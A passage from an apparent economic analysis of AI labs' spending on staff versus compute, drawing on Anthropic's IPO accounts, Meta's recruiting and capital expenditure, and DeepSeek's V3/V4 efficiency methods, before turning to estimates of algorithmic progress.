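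The company-wide figures give a looser limit. Anthropic spent about $8.0 billion on things other than compute. At least $2.7 billion of this went to cloud companies and other partners in fees for selling Claude, judging by the increase that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports. That leaves at most $5.3 billion for all staff, plus data, offices and lawyers.

| What counts as staff cost, first half of 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of research compute |
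|---|---|---|
| Recorded stock pay alone, all staff | $2.2 billion | $0.37 |
| Research expense other than compute | at most $3.8 billion | $0.64 |
| All expenses except compute and partner fees | at most $5.3 billion | $0.90 |
| The same, plus the unrecorded $2.9 billion | at most $8.2 billion | $1.39 |

At OpenAI in 2024, the ratio was 14 cents with salaries alone and 30 cents with a rough allowance for equity. Anthropic's recorded stock pay alone exceeds that. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply, which made new stock awards more expensive, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that it uses more people per chip.

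Anthropic's compute per employee appears to have grown. Its revenue per employee over twelve months was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Dividing revenue by these figures implies that staff grew from about 1,800–2,100 to 5,300. Quarterly spending on compute rose from $2.05 billion to $9.86 billion over the same year, so compute spending per employee grew 1.6- to 1.9-fold. Part of that growth reflects a higher price for some of the compute, and most employees may not be researchers.

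Anthropic's matching of employee donations could also count as pay. The company recorded $2.0 billion for this in the third quarter. The money goes to charities, but the promise of matching may help Anthropic recruit people who plan to give their shares away. Counting it as a staff benefit would raise labour's share of that quarter's spending by 11 percentage points.

### Earlier estimates of the staff share

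The best-known estimates of staff's share of a model's cost predate these accounts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost when equity was included, and roughly a fifth to a third without it. Hardware accounted for most of the rest, and energy for 2% to 6%.

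Anthropic's ceiling of 39% falls inside that range, but this is weak evidence that the division has stayed the same, because the two calculations cover different things. Cottier and colleagues counted the people who worked on one model and had to assume how much compute its experiments used, allowing for total development compute of 1.2 to 4 times the final training run. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs.

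The assumed ratio of total compute to the final run's compute greatly affects the estimated staff share. If a model's development is estimated to have cost $40 million in staff and $60 million in compute, using a ratio of 2.2, the staff share is 40%. If the true ratio was ten, compute cost about $270 million and the staff share falls to 13%. That share is too low if the extra experiments also needed staff who weren't counted. Buntz reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, which also trains models, has said that compute costs his team far more than its employees.

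### Customers and researchers on the same chips

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the opportunity cost of an experiment when customers are waiting for chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent at most $2.38 billion on serving customers, or $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. Deducting the $3.2 billion it spent on sales, marketing and partner fees leaves $5.50. If Anthropic could have sold more chip time on the same terms, using $1 million worth of it, measured at cost, for an experiment meant giving up $5.5 million.

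The next customer probably brings in less than the average one. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion. If customers used 27% of the added compute, the same share as in the first half, each additional dollar spent on serving them brought in about $4.60 in revenue. If they used all of it, each dollar brought in $1.25. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million over the same period.

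Customers use the service most during working hours, so an experiment that runs overnight may displace nobody. A laboratory can schedule small, interruptible jobs overnight, but a training run that needs thousands of chips for weeks takes them away from customers day and night.

Anthropic nevertheless gave most of its compute to research while turning demand away. One reason is that customers compare models and can switch. Nolan reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. On this view, research compute brings in revenue later, when the company has a better model to sell. The accounts do not link any quarter's revenue to earlier experiments, so they cannot be used to confirm this.

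### Commitments of $900 billion and the cost of short notice

About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due through 2030, as Mint reports, and payments continue until 2045. In the year to September 2027, $70.7 billion falls due, according to Observer. At third-quarter rates, that is 1.8 times Anthropic's annual compute spending and slightly more than its annual revenue. Anthropic also has deals worth $150 billion to $175 billion that have no fixed dollar amount.

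Tom's Hardware listed the conditions under which Anthropic can leave its main contracts. The table gives five of them. For Google, it uses the higher figure that Rijo (2026) found in the first November amendment (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Early exit for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases, starting from 2026 | only if Broadcom defaults |
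| Google | about $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | only after an uncorrected breach by Google |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only after an uncorrected breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | after an uncorrected breach, or for capacity not delivered |

These contracts fix how much compute Anthropic pays for and let it decide what to run. Managers can move chips from serving customers to running experiments in a day, but they cannot spend the money committed to Amazon on salaries. If Anthropic finds in 2028 that good researchers add more per dollar than chips do, it can hire more people, but it will still owe the minimum payments in addition to any new salaries.

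The SpaceX agreement is the main exception. At full delivery it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. At the highest staff cost in the earlier table, about $3.1 million per employee per year, that would pay for 12,000 people, more than twice Anthropic's whole workforce. No laboratory could find and train that many researchers in 90 days, so although Anthropic can cancel the contract, it has little scope to move the money from chips to staff quickly.

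Staff costs are easier to reverse in principle. An employee who leaves generally gives up any unvested share awards, and the expense disappears. Most of those awards also use no cash. But the listing lets Anthropic turn shares into compute more directly, because it can now sell them on the market and spend the proceeds on chips. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion.

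A company that fears long commitments can buy less compute in advance and rent more when demand appears. Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if growth came a year later than planned, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt", according to Hindustan Times.

Anthropic bought much of its third-quarter compute late, spending $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, just over half of its compute bill. Rijo reports that the company named this spending and the $2.0 billion of donation matching as the main causes of its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic did not publish how much more the short-term capacity cost than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A premium of only 13% would account for the whole loss, since the same capacity would then have cost $4.43 billion under a multi-year contract.

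Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity in its own dedicated data centres. That would lower the cost of each experiment and commit more of the budget years ahead.

### Meta: pay offers, data centres and job cuts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, pays for AI research out of advertising revenue. In 2025 it tried to catch up with OpenAI and Google by spending heavily on staff and compute. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new research organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

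That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed this at a staff meeting, according to The Verge. He said that only a few leadership roles attracted such sums, and that the offers combined several kinds of pay and were not signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that they had received $100 million for signing.

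The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. The total depended on bonuses and Meta's share price, so it was closer to a best case than a salary. Tulloch refused at first, then joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that neither side published.

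Good evidence shows that Meta offered a few people packages worth tens of millions of dollars a year or more, but it does not support the claim that $100 million was normal pay for an AI researcher.

Meta's spending on equipment was far larger than any of these offers. Its capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Meta forecast $115–135 billion for 2026, and in April it raised the range to $125–145 billion. Fifty people on Deitke's reported terms would cost $3.1 billion a year, about 4% of the 2025 figure. Capital expenditure also includes servers for advertising and social networks, so it overstates what Meta spends on AI research. It also includes the full price of equipment that lasts for years, whereas Anthropic's accounts mostly show a year's rent.

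Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2025 interview with The Information that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it took to get the 50 to 70 best researchers. He also said that AI researchers asked him for as few subordinates and as many GPUs as possible. If so, compute per researcher is part of what a laboratory offers recruits, and a laboratory short of chips has to offer more of something else, such as salary.

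At the same time, Meta was cutting other staff. In April 2026 it told employees that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, roughly 8,000 jobs, partly to offset its other investments, the largest of which by far was AI infrastructure. If each job cost $400,000 a year, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year. At the midpoint of Meta's forecast, capital spending would be $63 billion higher in 2026 than in 2025, so a year's savings would cover about 5% of the increase. If the cost of the extra equipment is spread over five years of use, it comes to $12.6 billion a year, and the savings would cover about a quarter of that.

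Cutting staff could finance only a small part of Meta's programme. In October 2026 the company was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, its largest equity sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

Meta bid up the pay of a few researchers while cutting thousands of other jobs, many of them unrelated to AI research. Average pay across the company would not show either change. Estimating whether compute replaces labour requires the number and pay of research staff, which Meta does not publish.

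### What a researcher's 1% improvement is worth

Very large pay offers can make sense when a company spends billions on compute. Doubling Anthropic's estimated research compute for the first half of 2026 gives about $12 billion a year. Suppose a researcher finds a method that gets the same results from 1% less compute. The chips this frees are worth

0.01 × $12 billion = $120 million a year.

The same improvement at a laboratory that spends $1 billion would be worth $10 million. The next table shows how large a lasting improvement one person would need to contribute to cover the annual cost of each publicised Meta package. Altman's figure of $100 million is spread over four years for comparison.

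| Package | Cost per year | Gain needed with $12 billion of research compute | Gain needed with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million over four years | $25 million | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| $1.5 billion over six years | $250 million | 2.1% | 25% |

More generally, the production function also implies that an extra unit of labour adds more research when a laboratory has more compute and the same staff. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in compute doubles the research that extra unit adds if σ is 2, and more than triples it if σ is 0.5. High pay for researchers therefore does not show whether people and compute are substitutes.

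The $120 million depends on the price of compute. Most of Anthropic's contracts don't allow it to return chips, so it could not have recovered the money by giving back 1% of them, but it could have run more experiments, served more customers or rented less at short notice. Selling the capacity at the average return for the first half of 2026 would have brought in several times $120 million. The $12 billion is also out of date. If research took two thirds of compute in the third quarter, research was costing about $26 billion a year, and 1% of that was $260 million.

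Few improvements help with every use of research compute, and a method that helps with only some uses is worth less. If a method only makes final training runs cheaper, and these take 10% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a 1% improvement saves $12 million. A method that also makes finished models cheaper to run reduces the cost of serving customers too.

Deciding how much of a gain to credit to one person is harder, because it depends on what would have happened if the laboratory had not hired them. If a colleague would have found the same method a month later, the hire brought forward one month of savings, or $10 million. Such cases may be common, since algorithmic efficiency improves by 1% every four days at the rate of roughly 2.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for matching GPT-2. A new method can also lose its value when a better one replaces it.

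Managers have to decide on an offer before they know what the researcher will achieve. A candidate with a one-in-ten chance of producing the full $120 million saving has an expected value of $12 million in the first year. Past success is an imperfect guide to that chance because it may have depended on a former employer's chips, code and colleagues.

If a rival learns the method, the original laboratory still needs 1% less compute, but it loses its cost advantage over that rival, and competition may lead it to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. Methods can leak when researchers change employers, because they take their experience with them even when they take no documents. Hiring a rival's researcher may therefore be worth more than that person's future ideas alone.

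A hire's value depends partly on their effect on colleagues. Someone who improves the judgement of fifty others may add far more value that way than through any method credited to them. But a huge offer can make other staff ask for more pay. If Anthropic had to raise the pay of 1,000 colleagues by $100,000 a year, the extra $100 million would use up most of the gain in the example.

People on a larger team can also slow one another down. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation but spared the small group of newly recruited researchers at its centre. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision, and that each person would have more responsibility.

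## DeepSeek: algorithmic work when chips are scarce

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, has far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has repeatedly released models that perform nearly as well as theirs. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek therefore trained its best-known models on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

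In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He also guessed that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought half of that gap came from weaker model designs and training methods, and half from getting less out of the data. Research staff could work on both problems without more chips.

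### What DeepSeek changed in V3

DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three main ways of saving compute or memory.

The largest saving in training came from a design called mixture of experts. A conventional, or "dense", model uses all its parameters on every token, a token being a word or part of a word. In most layers of V3, the parameters sit in 256 small networks called experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. One further expert works on every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens required

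6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute, but it would probably also have performed better, so this ratio exaggerates the saving. A comparison with a dense model of similar ability is fairer. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that V2, its previous mixture-of-experts model, cost 42.5% less to train than its dense 67-billion-parameter model and performed better.

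Mixture of experts requires extra memory and communication. The chips must hold all 671 billion parameters, and because the experts sit on different chips, the system has to send data about each token between them. Communication between chips is the H800's main weakness. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote code that moves data for one batch while the chips calculate on another.

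The next change, latent attention, saves memory when the model runs. As a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. With V3's dimensions, the standard method would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses these into 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs. Many other developers save memory by sharing keys and values between parts of the model, which typically leaves 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. For a text of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number and 61 layers, the standard method would take about 400 gigabytes, five times the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800. The sharing method would take about 25 gigabytes and V3's method about 7.

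This lets one chip serve more customers at once and makes the long attempts in reinforcement learning cheaper, but it barely reduces the cost of pre-training.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been usual. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to send, and the chip can multiply twice as many per second. But rounding errors can build up over trillions of steps and spoil the model. To prevent this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that one extreme value would not ruin the precision of the rest. It also added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

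Comparing DeepSeek's model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the same year, helps to separate these effects. Willison points out that Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, on about the same amount of text. By the formula above, Llama also needed 11 times as many operations, since it has 405 billion active parameters and DeepSeek's model has 37 billion. Both runs therefore performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, so nearly all of the difference in chip-hours came from using fewer parameters per token. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication code let DeepSeek's chips do as much work per hour as Meta's, despite slower connections and a design that sends far more data between chips.

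### The $5.6 million figure, and what R1 added

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying the hours its chips worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

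This amounts to about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The arithmetic is correct, and the assumed rent is within the range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu use for Chinese companies. That range would put the total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The report explicitly excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from its total. (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to measure how much it contributes.) Because the total covers only chip-hours, it also omits salaries and data. The table doesn't include the cost of the separate reasoning model whose output DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

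The $5.6 million excludes the cost of finding the methods, including the work on latent attention. Liang said in the 36Kr interview that latent attention began as one young researcher's idea and that a team then worked on it for several months. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis believes the quoted cost was only a small part of the total bill. Even if DeepSeek had used only those 2,048 chips, renting them for a year would have cost $36 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the misunderstanding mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek stated the exclusion plainly.

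That reaction came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, in a paper in *Nature*. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. Adding V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

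R1 took much less compute to train than o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though how much less is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for V3, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as much for o1. DeepSeek also trained R1 after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

### V4: better methods and more compute

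DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. The same formula as before gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro's pre-training, three times V3's. At V3's operations per chip-hour and $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $16 million, though V4-Pro's design is different and the chips may be too. After sixteen months of work on efficiency, DeepSeek used more compute for its best model than it had for V3.

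V4-Flash is a better test of how far the methods had improved. Before post-training, it outscored the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own benchmarks, with exceptions including competition mathematics and one programming test. It has about a third of V3.2's 37 billion active parameters, but it trained on more than twice as much text as V3. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only a quarter less than V3's. DeepSeek therefore achieved much of the apparent reduction in size by training on more data, and the smaller model is cheaper to run.

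The compute and memory needed to run the model fell much further. On a million-token text, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for keys and values. It does this by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, using only the most relevant merged entries.

DeepSeek also worked out how fast the connections between chips need to be. For each pairing of a token with an expert, V4-Pro does 6hd operations and sends 3h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d the width of an expert. Communication can hide behind calculation as long as the chip's speed divided by its bandwidth is no more than

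6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte.

For this workload, a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second needs about 163 gigabytes per second of connection bandwidth, and anything faster is largely wasted. Code that overlaps computation with communication between chips ran the model 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong conventional code, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. A limit on the connection speed of exported chips harms a laboratory that can write such code less than one that can't.

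The savings also brought complications. Training was unstable, and DeepSeek found two remedies that work, though it doesn't understand why. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the design as "relatively complex" because, to reduce risk, the company kept many components that had passed preliminary tests. Finding out which ones it could drop would have taken more experiments.

### How many chips, and which

If DeepSeek secretly had plenty of chips, its work would be weak evidence about research under scarcity. According to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia chips before the 2022 controls and DeepSeek later used the cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s and many H20s, which are much slower. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek used lawfully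 acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek has disclosed the 2,048 H800s and some older A100s for preparatory experiments.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is 24 times the size of the V3 cluster. If it is right, V3's final run occupied about 4% of the company's chips for two months, leaving a great deal of compute for experiments. DeepSeek would still have had far less compute than OpenAI, whose fleet at the end of 2024 was equivalent to 386,000 H100s.

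The hardware used to train V4 is just as contested. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Huawei's Ascend processors, but Quartz (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows how the work was split between Huawei and Nvidia chips. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but did not say how they knew. Investigators have looked into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

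There is some reason to doubt that Ascend chips did most of the training. Tom's Hardware recounts reports that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them for R2, a planned successor to R1, even with Huawei's engineers on site. According to the reports, unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software caused the failures, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. A Huawei-led team later claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend chips, but pre-training requires more computation.

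Money became even less of a limit in 2026, when DeepSeek raised roughly 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at an implied valuation of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). At $2 an hour, that would rent more than 850,000 H800s for a year, if that many were available. Under the embargo, an extra chip may be worth far more to DeepSeek than its market rent.

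### Cheaper researchers

DeepSeek pays its researchers less than its American rivals do. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates that the American salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for living costs. At $2 an hour, a chip costs $17,500 a year, so a junior researcher's pay would cover about nine chips at DeepSeek and 20 at OpenAI.

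Under the cheapest-mix rule, a company facing these prices should use less compute per researcher even without an embargo. All else equal, DeepSeek's best ratio of compute to staff would be about 65% of the American one if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and 18% if σ is 2. An embargo lowers the ratio further. A small number of chips per researcher at DeepSeek is therefore partly a sensible response to Chinese salaries, and does not by itself measure how constrained the company is.

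Liang said in 2024 that he hired mainly recent graduates and people a few years into their careers, and that any of them could use the training cluster for an idea without approval. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, had to ask managers for extra compute. DeepSeek was a small company, and unrestricted access is easier to offer when few people want the chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a survey of 85 developers and researchers who used V4-Pro in their daily programming, so the company had at least 85 technical staff in 2026.

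Some of the labour behind V3 came from Nvidia, according to the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China. He said in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with the model and had produced "major training efficiency gains".

### Three ways to keep up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI asks whether laboratories like DeepSeek can make up for having about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lagging laboratory can try to find better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on the output of their models. These approaches narrow the gap only to the extent that they help the lagging laboratory more than the leaders, so if everyone becomes twice as efficient, the gap stays tenfold.

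Chip scarcity may speed up innovation because it forces researchers to look for savings and makes risks cheaper. A new design that fails might waste a $5 million run, whereas the same failure at a leading laboratory could cost hundreds of millions. The results include latent attention and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which DeepSeek compares several attempts at the same problem instead of training a second model to judge them.

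Epoch AI replies that compute-rich laboratories also innovate quickly because they can run more experiments, which use most research compute. They can test whether a method still works at large scale, and some methods save more compute in larger runs. They also pay more and can hire researchers away from other laboratories. Language models based on the Transformer (the design behind almost all of today's systems), the study of how performance grows with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies also had more researchers and more money for pay. Epoch AI concedes that the inventions may not have needed much compute.

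Other teams can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of o1.

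But a company that copies a method still has to find out which details matter, and then needs perhaps three months for a new training run while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can copy too, especially from a company like DeepSeek that publishes its methods and models. When OpenAI or Google adopts a DeepSeek technique, it saves ten times as much compute as DeepSeek does. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute on experiments, which they would have had little reason to do if they could simply adopt finished methods.

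Epoch AI finds distillation from the leaders' models the most promising of the three. DeepSeek demonstrated it with its own models. It trained smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, of roughly 5,000 tokens each. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on competition mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for R1. By the usual formula, training that version on one pass through the 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is around 600 chip-hours at V3's rate, or $1,200, on top of what Alibaba spent on the original model and DeepSeek on R1.

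Such results overstate the general benefit. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Distilled models tend to do worse on questions that depend on broad knowledge, and a laboratory still needs its own reinforcement learning to train a model for long, multi-step tasks. Based on evidence from a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes compute several times more effective, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Leading laboratories can respond by restricting access to their best models.

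### What the lag of open-weight models measures

DeepSeek releases "open-weight" models, which means it publishes their parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies with limited compute. How far these models lag behind the best closed models is a rough measure of how well the three routes work.

DeepSeek estimates, based on reasoning benchmarks, that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months. Outside estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models, open or not, had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and its April essay described the lag of open models as "constant-ish". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that open models lag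 by four to eight months.

A lag in months implies a rough ratio of effective compute. If the leaders' physical compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's fleet has, and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold, their effective compute grows tenfold a year. A laboratory six months behind has the effective compute that the leaders had six months ago, which is 1/√10, or about a third, of what they have now. If it has only a tenth of their physical compute, it must be getting about three times as much out of each unit. The multiple is nearly six for a three-month lag and about two for an eight-month lag. These multiples agree with Epoch AI's guess about distillation, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement is weak evidence.

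Part of that threefold advantage came from work the leaders paid for, so it doesn't prove that clever research can replace two thirds of the compute. OpenAI's experiments showed that reasoning models work, and Claude's answers contain the results of Anthropic's training. The lag therefore doesn't measure how fast DeepSeek would have progressed alone. If the leaders' compute stopped growing, followers might catch up for a while, but they would then have fewer new results to copy.

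The lag would also be steady if methods had replaced no additional compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American companies has not changed much, and a constant ratio of compute would be enough to explain a constant lag. Benchmarks also add error to estimates of the lag, because developers can tune models to the tests, and a leading company may use its best model internally for months before outsiders can compare other models with it.

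The next few years should be more informative, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls hold back their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI doubts that the gap in capabilities will narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said it may already be widening. If the leaders' advantage in compute grew from tenfold to thirtyfold and the lag stayed at six months, followers would have to get about nine times as much as the leaders from each unit of compute, up from three times. That increase could come from their own research or from better copying, and telling which would require tracing where each method came from.

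## Which algorithmic improvements need large experiments

Researchers have studied the methods behind today's language models in two main ways. Some measure how much compute each method saves by removing it from a small model or by scaling up rival designs. Others add up the compute that the inventors used. A laboratory that runs short of chips can make up part of the shortfall through its research staff if they can find and check better methods in small trial runs. If it has to test every idea at close to full size, the shortage will deprive it of many new ideas as well as large runs.

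### Compute needed for the same result

If a method matches an older one's performance with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Researchers estimate progress across the field by comparing models from different years in the same way.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, compute efficiency rose nearly threefold a year.

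Later estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. Its own best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Few developers disclose their training compute, so comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Compounding that fivefold gain monthly would give a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

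The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the chosen level of performance. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a more serious problem with the statistical method, which divides the yearly improvement by the benefit of using more data. If developers with weaker algorithms compensate by training on more data, the method underestimates that benefit and so overestimates the rate of progress. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the rate is overstated by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

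Comparisons of released models also show little about whether a method's benefit depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not test this because it had too few starting models covering a wide enough range of compute. Controlled experiments can vary scale directly.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual methods behind the gain between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, where loss measures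 how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

Most of the gains were small:

- Rescaling the numbers before each block of the model, instead of after it, gave 1.87.
- AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67 over the older SGD.
- Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order, gave 1.44 over the original transformer's method.
- SwiGLU, a newer formula inside the model's layers, gave 1.17.
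- Schedules for changing the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%.

The changes also produced a smaller gain together than their separate results predicted. Reversing four post-2017 changes at once removed a gain of only 1.33 times, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55. The full set of changes, including the switch from the LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 times instead of the predicted 21.7. Engineers tune the parts of a model to work together, so putting one old part into a modern model may do more damage than it did in the model it came from.

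Gundlach and colleagues then used estimates from other research for methods they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains from the methods they had tested gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the slope of the loss curve matters

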